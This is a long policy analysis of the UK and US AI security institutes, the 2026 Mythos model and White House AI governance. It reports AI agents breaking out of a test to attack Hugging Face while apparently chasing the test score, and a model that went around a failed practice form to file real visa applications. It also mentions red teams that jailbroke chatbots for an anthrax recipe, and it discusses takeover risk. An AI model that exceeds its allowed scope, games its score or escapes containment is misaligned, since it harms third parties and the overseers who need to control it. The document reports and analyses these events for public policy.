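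The newspaper describes the institute's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. When a chatbot refused to tell four experts how to make anthrax, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems. In December 2025 the institute also reported that AI was helping people without expertise succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

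That work concerns misuse, a familiar problem for a security service. The institute has also worked on misalignment. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on keeping advanced AI under control. On 30 November 2026, at the request of the prime minister, Andy Burnham, the institute published a letter its directors had sent him (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their judgment that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors called themselves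 "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee it.

The institute's measurements support part of this. It found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). These measurements are good evidence that autonomous systems are becoming more capable, but much weaker evidence about whether they will do what people want, where the directors were relying on their expert judgment. Still, the letter strongly suggests that the institute did not stop worrying about misalignment when it changed its name.

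In October 2026 the government also promised the institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers said the money was needed to withstand cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats". Work on loss of control therefore receives some of the money that the government justifies mainly on other grounds.

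### The American centre's smaller record

In September 2025 the American centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were weaker than the best American ones and much easier for an attacker to hijack. The report followed directly from Lutnick's list of tasks. The centre's partnership with Scale AI began in February 2025, before the renaming, and produced its first benchmark (a standard test for models) in October 2026.

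The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and that the best got about 67 per cent. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. These are Scale's own results, and the company sells services to AI developers. The benchmark measures what a model knows and whether it will answer, and a correct answer does not enable a novice to produce a weapon. Scale keeps the questions secret, which is a sensible precaution against models learning them in training.

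The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency was standing in. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A larger budget would suit the company whether it wants a competent examiner or a friendly one with no power to compel it.

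The centre could be studying misalignment without telling anyone. Its mandate covers hacking, and an agent that breaks out of a test is partly a hacking problem. In August, Congress began asking why the reports on model safety had stopped. Until the centre answers, outsiders have evidence of its work on misuse and on foreign models, but almost none of any work on misalignment in American models.

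### Did the word "security" protect the work?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, made the case for the new label in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review in May 2025. Vance had made clear that the administration was finished with talk of AI safety. Frazier thought AI security could succeed where safety had failed, because national security has support in both parties and rules aimed at a few new dangers, such as AI that helps small groups design pathogens, would leave most businesses alone. He wanted governments to handle bias and fake media with existing laws. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie similarly saw the American change as the institute's core mission continuing under another name, with bipartisan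 support.

Events partly support them. The Trump administration kept the American institute when it could have closed it. Britain's institute survived a change of prime minister and a reorganisation that moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*), and its funding increased. But the two institutes fared very differently after both governments adopted security language within four months of each other. Britain's had strong backing before the change. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created it, and Labour ministers continued to fund it. That support probably helped it more than the new name did.

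Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, criticises the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. In Britain, UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who accepted that national security matters but feared that a whole range of harms to people and society would go unaddressed. The end of the bias work is a real loss for people whom a biased system might refuse a loan or a job, but bias is a separate issue from catastrophic risk, and advocates whose main fear is extinction lost little.

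The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raises a different concern, that the partnership with the defence laboratory points towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Kyle described the laboratory's role as assessing dual-use capabilities, which have both civilian and military uses. Assessing a capability does not mean adopting it, but people who learn how well a model can attack a network also learn how to attack with it. The British institute's published work in 2026 does not look like a military programme, though two years of public work cannot rule out that a routine partnership could lead to one over a longer period.

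Frazier's definition of an AI security problem shows how the narrowing happens. It covers dangers in which a new capability lets "malicious actors" do what they could not do before. It leaves out misalignment, although losing control of a machine would also be a very new danger. Kyle avoided this by including one sentence about risks from the models themselves. Lutnick's statement has no such sentence, and the American centre's known work fits the narrower definition. The risks written into the remit seem to have mattered more than whether the name contained "safety" or "security".

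### Who decides what gets tested

Kyle and Lutnick renamed the institutes in 2025 by announcement, which a department can do without declaring an emergency. Kyle said he was protecting citizens, institutions and democratic values from people who would misuse AI, while Lutnick cited American innovation and national security.

Burnham went further on 30 November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" and that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI. This is an attempt at macrosecuritization, a security claim made on behalf of everyone. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must report incidents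 quickly, independent experts must be able to check them, and the public must be confident that AI does good. So far the companies have only been asked to cooperate. Burnham spoke days after a cyberattack took Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, so a familiar kind of threat helped his warning about control of AI reach the public.

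In Britain, work on loss of control moved into a security body with little narrowing. In the United States, loss of control disappeared from the official list of tasks. This is evidence that the concern was displaced, but not that competition with China was the reason. Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation.

Access to new models depends on the companies, and increasingly on the White House. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Tests of Mythos also helped to prompt action in Washington. By September Anthropic was saying that no organisation outside the United States had the model's successor, Mythos 5.1. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* summarises a Politico report, citing two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI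 and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

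CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the White House planned to take in three of the American centre's senior officials, and that Lutnick had already invited two presidential advisers to help run the centre. Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre prominence and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objected that leaving model safety to executive discretion and secrecy pushes privacy, consumer protection and civil rights aside. Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting private evaluators, whose access the companies can limit and whose contracts they can end. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role was left for government testing if the largest companies arranged their own.

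## The White House response to Mythos and the agent incidents of 2026

Two developments in 2026 help explain why the White House wanted closer control of model testing. In April Anthropic announced a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and over the summer several companies' own AI agents entered computer systems without being told to. Until then, officials could dismiss much of what safety advocates feared as speculation about future systems. These events were harder to dismiss, so they are a fair test of whether alarming evidence makes security officials take catastrophic risk seriously.

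### Mythos and the "separate national security moment"

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected organisations, not the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. In the British AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence about poorly protected companies than about a well-guarded bank or military network.

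Anthropic and the White House began talking again only a month after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 1 May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the company was still a supply chain risk, but he called Mythos a "separate national security moment" because the government had to protect its networks against what such a model could do.

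Michael separated the company from its model, which let him keep Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts while still treating Mythos as the Pentagon's business. He also described the danger narrowly, as weaknesses in American networks that a capable model could find. Repairing those weaknesses makes sense whoever controls the model, but it does not address the risk of a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend.

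In June Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine frontier models before public release. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), he seems to have been reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. This was a real change for the administration, and evidence about one familiar kind of danger seems to have been enough to cause it.

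### Agents in other people's systems

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could attack computer systems, after the company's safeguards failed to keep them inside the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. No outside criminal or foreign government had directed them.

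Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers quickly identified similar incidents, previously undiscovered or undisclosed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the British research centre GovAI, describes another in which agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Anthropic also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

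The agents also reached US government websites. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed some of them and that the company had paused training of its latest models. In October Anthropic disclosed a separate case, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

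Although the visa applications did almost no harm, they are a simpler example of the problem than the Hugging Face attack. The model was doing roughly what Anthropic had asked, but it treated an obstacle as something to get around, and instructions to fill in a form do not normally include a warning against applying for a visa.

### Hacking, product failure or loss of control

Officials described these events in different ways that implied different remedies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, mostly spoke of AI risk as a cybersecurity problem. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Clayton thought AI "amplifies" existing risks to digital infrastructure. He wanted to strengthen that infrastructure and stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

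The government has good reason to treat a break-in by an AI agent as hacking. The victim suffers the same damage whatever the intruder's motive, and federal agencies already trace intrusions, warn other targets and repair networks. But those agencies usually look for an enemy, and the intruder in July was an American company's agent. Staying ahead of China would not have prevented the break-in, and a more capable agent in the same badly secured test could have done more damage.

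Clayton also described the incidents as product failures. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said on 17 October (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He rejected the idea that a company could escape blame because its agent had acted autonomously. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, likewise said that companies that think they are releasing harmful products they cannot control should take seriously their duties under existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

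This approach gives companies a reason to take care and doesn't require agreement in Congress. It is also a response to executives who warn about their own technology while continuing to sell it. Its weakness is that liability takes effect after the damage and depends on an injured person suing a company that can pay. The visa applications injured nobody, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions. Liability therefore deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes.

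The third description, loss of control, appeared in a technical paper of 16 October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) came from the agency that sets technical standards, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. The paper defines an "SI control incident", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". Three things must be true of such an incident:

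1. One or more AI agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker directed.
2. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator has imposed, even if the operator never wrote them down.
3. Those measures exist to limit the task or to keep people in charge of it.

The Hugging Face attack clearly fits the definition. The visa applications probably do too, since Anthropic meant the model to stay on a practice form, although a company could argue that 20 useless applications are not "significant". The definition does not cover cases where a criminal tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack or a foreign spy steals a model.

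This is the best evidence in the episode that security bodies adopted a concern about misalignment. The definition does not require damage or a malicious motive, so it covers near misses, and the NSA, an intelligence agency, endorsed it. But the paper's practices are voluntary, and they cover how developers prepare for and respond to incidents. They do not address whether a developer should train a particular system at all.

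Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the American testing centre from 2024 to 2026, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the same events. He still advises the centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for complete control.

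The missing elements matter a great deal, because an agent without them might not resist being shut down. Still, the agents attacked another company while pursuing only a test score, so a modest goal offers little reassurance. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is a personal judgment, and the incidents cannot confirm it.

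### The White House Accord

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, but he also asked the companies for commitments. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Amodei signed four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of his company. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply the Pentagon's classified networks, did not sign.

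The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking or gaining access that nobody intended.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. Oversight by the company's board.

The terms respond to the summer's events. They apply during training as well as after release, which matters because the July attack began in a test. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This provision, in a document Trump signed, is close to a definition of alignment.

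However, the Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI and appears to have no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and described it as self-policing. Crowell & Moring read it as a step in the opposite direction from the June order, which had planned for the government to examine models itself.

Outside audits can work well when the law supports them. Publicly traded American companies must have their accounts audited, a supervisory board sets standards for the auditors, and executives can go to prison for false statements. The Accord uses outside auditors but lacks these legal supports. It may still have some indirect force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a safety promise might count as deception. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five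 Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the government and others to take part.

### Calling everything super intelligence

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in official letters, reports and websites, as far as the law allows. Statutes keep the old term because a president cannot reword them by order. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the change does not create a new technical definition.

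Researchers had used "superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems beyond human ability, and many of their warnings were specifically about those systems. Under the order, the word covers everything from such a system to a chatbot on a government website, so an official who wants to warn about superintelligence in the older sense now needs another word. Another order issued the same day created one such chatbot, to help people find federal services on America.gov.

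Trump had a simpler reason for disliking the word "artificial" than a wish to suppress the warnings. Agencies can still write precise definitions under the new term, as the NSA and its co-authors did two weeks later. The order describes the technology's promise and potential, which makes AI sound more important without saying that it is more dangerous. Securitization requires a threat as well as an important subject, and the order names no threat.

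### The charter of the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton leads it, with three deputies: Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Kupor from the personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The four leaders' current and past roles span intelligence, defence, consumer protection and technology investment, but none of them is a specialist in AI safety.

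The announcement surprised Congress and Silicon Valley. The fullest account of the group's charter is N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy obtained by Politico. Under the charter, the Force is to find ways for government and companies to prepare for and respond to threats to the homeland and the American people. The charter lists finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and emphasizes biosecurity and the water supply. The Force is also to review how AI companies notify the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

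Most of these are dangers that a hostile person could create for American institutions with AI. Mint's November opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes Clayton's task as making "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". The word "enabled" fits a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen better than it fits the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was using the agents to carry out that attack.

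The Force must also write a report on AI's risks, including threats to civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The inclusion of civil liberties is unexpected, because the administration had punished Anthropic for refusing to drop a limit on surveillance. Including excessive regulation is reasonable in principle, since bad rules can do harm. But the president who ordered the report had already ruled out federal regulation of AI, so the Force knows which conclusion he would welcome.

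Under the charter, companies are ultimately responsible for the risks their models amplify, and the government's role is to understand the changes under way and enforce existing laws. One possible exception, reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, is the charter's proposal to examine whether the law should require companies to report security breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards.

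Trump said that the Force would deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. After the Force's first meeting, the White House added civil liberties advocates and law enforcement agencies to the groups it would consult. Neither list mentions safety advocates or independent AI researchers, though safety advocates could take part as a public interest group.

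The Force must report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement, or by 12 February if it began when the group adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Wiles can extend the work or move it to another agency. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor as Trump's AI adviser, are advising the group from outside government.

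### What the Force has done

Its first case was the visa applications. Before their first formal meeting, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not accept late incident reports, poor repairs or attempts to avoid responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repetition.

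The meeting on 15 October divided up the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and Stan between them name these groups:

| Task | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the Accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Incident reporting and response | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
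| A study of AI risks, from the president's science advisers | Sacks |

The study covers cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject puts loss of control on the White House's agenda, beside two subjects that security officials already understood. But the man leading the study had responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace by saying that the companies could slow down on their own. Participants in the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

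Incident reporting is where the Force could change the most in a short time. GovAI found serious gaps in the existing rules. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but the EU does not require an independent investigation. The public learned of the summer's incidents from the companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. A mandatory American system with a low threshold and independent investigators would fix much of this. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting beyond frontier models. They cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models, running on local computers, could power a self-spreading program. A system that covers only a handful of large companies would miss such an incident.

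The Force also has to decide whether its priority is learning about incidents or punishing companies for them. A company that expects a penalty for every mistake has a reason not to look for them, and an agent's unauthorised action may go unnoticed if nobody looks. American aviation faces the same problem and partly solves it with a confidential reporting system that gives pilots limited protection when they admit errors. The leaders' warning targets late notification and poor repairs, which leaves room for a similar compromise. But Anthropic reported its own visa case, and a public reprimand soon followed. Michael, who is designing the reporting process, also wrote the memorandum that described Anthropic as hostile. The company has to trust that officials will not use its safety reports as evidence against it.

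The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the White House group. Its founding memorandum concerns misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, fraudsters and other lawbreakers (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). The task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors have less experience with crimes that no person intended than with people who use AI to commit crimes, though a department official has promised to press companies to keep safeguards on how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

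Clayton also cited a more traditional case of alleged espionage. On 13 October prosecutors announced the arrest of a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an office where staff discussed confidential business. Clayton said the case showed why winning the AI race is "a national security prerogative". Such a case is a much stronger reason to protect companies' secrets than to develop AI faster, since stolen secrets help a rival more when the leading company has more of them.

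Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, both Democrats, doubted that a task force could replace enforceable safeguards. Trahan said the plan had no backing from Congress. The president opposes regulation, but Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will be in a position to write it when the Force delivers its report.

### A threat to the country, and a place for control

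The White House declared that American leadership, infrastructure and citizens were under threat, but Trump did not accept the broader claim that humanity was. The measures that followed were mostly unexceptional: voluntary testing, a voluntary Accord, a temporary task force and an instruction about vocabulary. The strongest step was the task force's demand for immediate notification, but no new law supports it. Mandatory reporting would be a bigger change, though still ordinary regulation of the kind airlines and banks already face. The administration has used the language of national security partly to avoid such rules, with Kupor and Trump both arguing that adversaries would continue if the United States slowed down.

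Alarming evidence made officials take some catastrophic-risk concerns more seriously. Cyberattack received the most attention after Mythos, and the Accord, the charter and the science advisers' study all cover biological weapons. The study also covers loss of control, which now has an official definition. This suggests that security bodies do not simply ignore dangers without a human enemy, but officials treated loss of control mainly as a matter of managing incidents. The request that followed most directly from fear of losing control was for more time before companies build stronger systems. Trump rejected it before the Force existed, so the Force cannot be the reason it was set aside, but the Force's charter does not reopen the question.

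Intelligence and defence officials gained authority over a subject the Commerce Department had handled, and the FTC gained a role. The six companies got a direct agreement with the president and ongoing talks with Clayton. Anthropic kept both but remained shut out of Pentagon work. Outsiders can still send proposals, and in October Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published one that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Force would learn from these disclosures how far AI systems are already building their successors, the development that had led Amodei to ask for a slower pace.

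## Safety advocates' access to government, 2023–2026

Officials can take up a warning without meeting the people who gave it. Company leaders have had the most access by most measures, including seats on official bodies and meetings at the White House. Defence experts at places such as the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have usually had access because they already advise the armed forces. Independent safety advocates have no product the government wants, and most lack a security clearance.

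### The Senate forums of 2023

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and promised a series of private "Insight Forums". He hosted them with another Democrat and two Republicans. Fortune (2023) reports a total of 165 guests over nine sessions, from September to December.

The first forum had 22 guests, about 60 per cent of them well-known figures from large technology companies. More than 65 senators attended but were not allowed to ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that companies could lobby Congress there with nobody to challenge them. Later sessions had a more mixed guest list, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the second.

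The last two forums, held on 6 December 2023, covered the risk of AI catastrophe and then national security. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists everyone who came. The table sorts the guests by employer and adds the Homeland Security board of 2024. A few people, such as Eric Schmidt, would fit in more than one column.

| Body | Companies, investors and trade groups | Defence and foreign policy experts | Independent safety advocates | Others |
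|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum on catastrophic risk | 7 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Forum on national security | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Homeland Security AI board | 13 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The three advocates were Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Schumer began by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Bourgon put his in double digits. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide. He told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Russell was a party to the argument, so his account is not neutral, and two of the seven guests from business worked on safety, at Anthropic and OpenAI.

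At the national security forum, Schumer mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times in an opening statement of about 450 words. The guests discussed military procurement, the war in Ukraine and "big bets" on AI. The only guests to balance the defence and technology companies were the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center and a union of federal engineers, and Miller judged the forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums. The ACLU objected to a "two-tiered approach", in which most agencies would have strong safeguards but military and intelligence agencies would have sweeping exemptions.

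The same four senators chose both guest lists, so a change of party or host cannot explain the difference between them. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was the only organisation with someone at both sessions. Nobody who worked mainly on whether AI systems can be controlled was at the defence session to raise that question when the discussion turned to putting AI into the armed forces. It was natural to invite defence people to that session, though, and the safety advocates had just had a two-hour session of their own.

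Schumer said then that legislation was months away, not years. Almost three years later, Congress still had no general law on AI safety.

### A board of chief executives

The Department of Homeland Security named its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and telephone networks. Federal News Network listed all 22 members. Thirteen were company heads, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai and the chief executive of the arms maker Northrop Grumman. Three were public officials, and the other six came from civil rights groups, research institutes and similar bodies. None of those six represented an organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk, so independent safety advocates lost no seat when the board closed.

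The board lost its members on the day Trump took office, when Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary, ended every membership on the department's advisory committees. In his memo, quoted in TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move*, he wrote of eliminating the "misuse of resources" and prioritising national security. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), the writer accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss these ones without replacements ready.

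On 7 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the board altogether. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) lists seven other bodies abolished at the same time, including a tribal council, an academic partnership and a data privacy committee, and cites a presidential order on shrinking the bureaucracy. Huffman did appeal to national security, but he applied the same words to tribal affairs as to AI, so they are poor evidence that anyone wanted to silence warnings about AI in particular.

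### The consortium, before and after

Safety organisations were much better represented in the consortium around the American AI Safety Institute. The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose about 200 members from more than 600 interested organisations (Crouse, 2024, *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*). The member list that NIST (2024) published in February includes METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, all of which work on catastrophic risk. RAND, CNAS, Palantir and Northrop Grumman were also members. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute are not on the list, though they may not have applied.

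Membership in the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium let safety advocacy groups take part in technical work on testing and standards but gave them no vote on policy. The consortium had grown to more than 290 members when it first met in person in December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

On 29 May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. It also restarted the group on chemical and biological security. None of the six new task groups is about loss of control. One works with the intelligence agencies' research arm on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts.

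Old members could stay if they signed an amendment to their agreement. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, explains the terms:

- Only organisations can join, and NIST screens each applicant.
- An organisation must name every person who takes part, even informally.
- Members may describe the consortium in public only with one prescribed paragraph.
- They must send opinion pieces to NIST for clearance before publishing.

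The prescribed paragraph states that NIST endorses no product, so one purpose is probably to stop companies from advertising their membership. The last rule may cover every opinion piece or only those about the consortium. Even if it covers only those about the consortium, it prevents a member from telling the public that a task group is neglecting a danger. That restriction matters less to a company than to a group that relies mainly on public criticism for influence. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, so members probably had little to take part in for some time before then.

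### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. It made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, the industry's main point of contact in government and chose it to lead unclassified testing of new models, including for their ability to act autonomously. It assigned classified testing of cyber capabilities to the NSA and nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. The memorandum also made foreign spying on American AI companies a top intelligence priority and told agencies to pass warnings to the companies (White House, 2024).

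This arrangement suited independent advocates fairly well, because an uncleared researcher could help the institute design a test and read some of the results. The memorandum also came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI and required extra checks on others.

Trump replaced the earlier memorandum on 5 June 2026 with one known as NSPM-11. White House officials complained in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the old one had imposed "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers, as they had been on Anthropic. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists the officials and agencies with new tasks: the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence, the NSA, the White House budget office and the federal personnel office. The list does not include the Commerce Department, which houses the renamed testing centre. The Electronic Privacy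 Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that NSPM-11 has no framework like the one it replaced.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees more caution in the same events, reading NSPM-11 together with Trump's voluntary testing order of 2 June. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the order asks companies to submit models up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". This gives the government a chance to examine models first, which supports Klare's reading. But companies still decide which outsiders count as trusted partners, so the order does not secure access for independent evaluators.

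### How clearances exclude people

When work on AI moves from a civilian institute to intelligence agencies, more of it becomes classified, and the rules on clearances then decide who can take part:

1. Nobody can apply for a clearance alone. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the person for a job that requires one.
2. With rare exceptions, the person must be an American citizen. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, is British and Canadian, and Bengio is Canadian. Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI are British.
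3. Investigators examine the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take many months.
4. A cleared person may see a document only if an official agrees that their work requires it, and must later submit writing on the subject for review before publishing it.

RAND runs research centres for the Pentagon, so it can sponsor staff for security clearances and give them secure rooms to work in. Companies with classified contracts can do the same. Organisations that turn down government contracts to stay independent have no sponsor, so they cannot do classified work even though their independence makes their criticism valuable.

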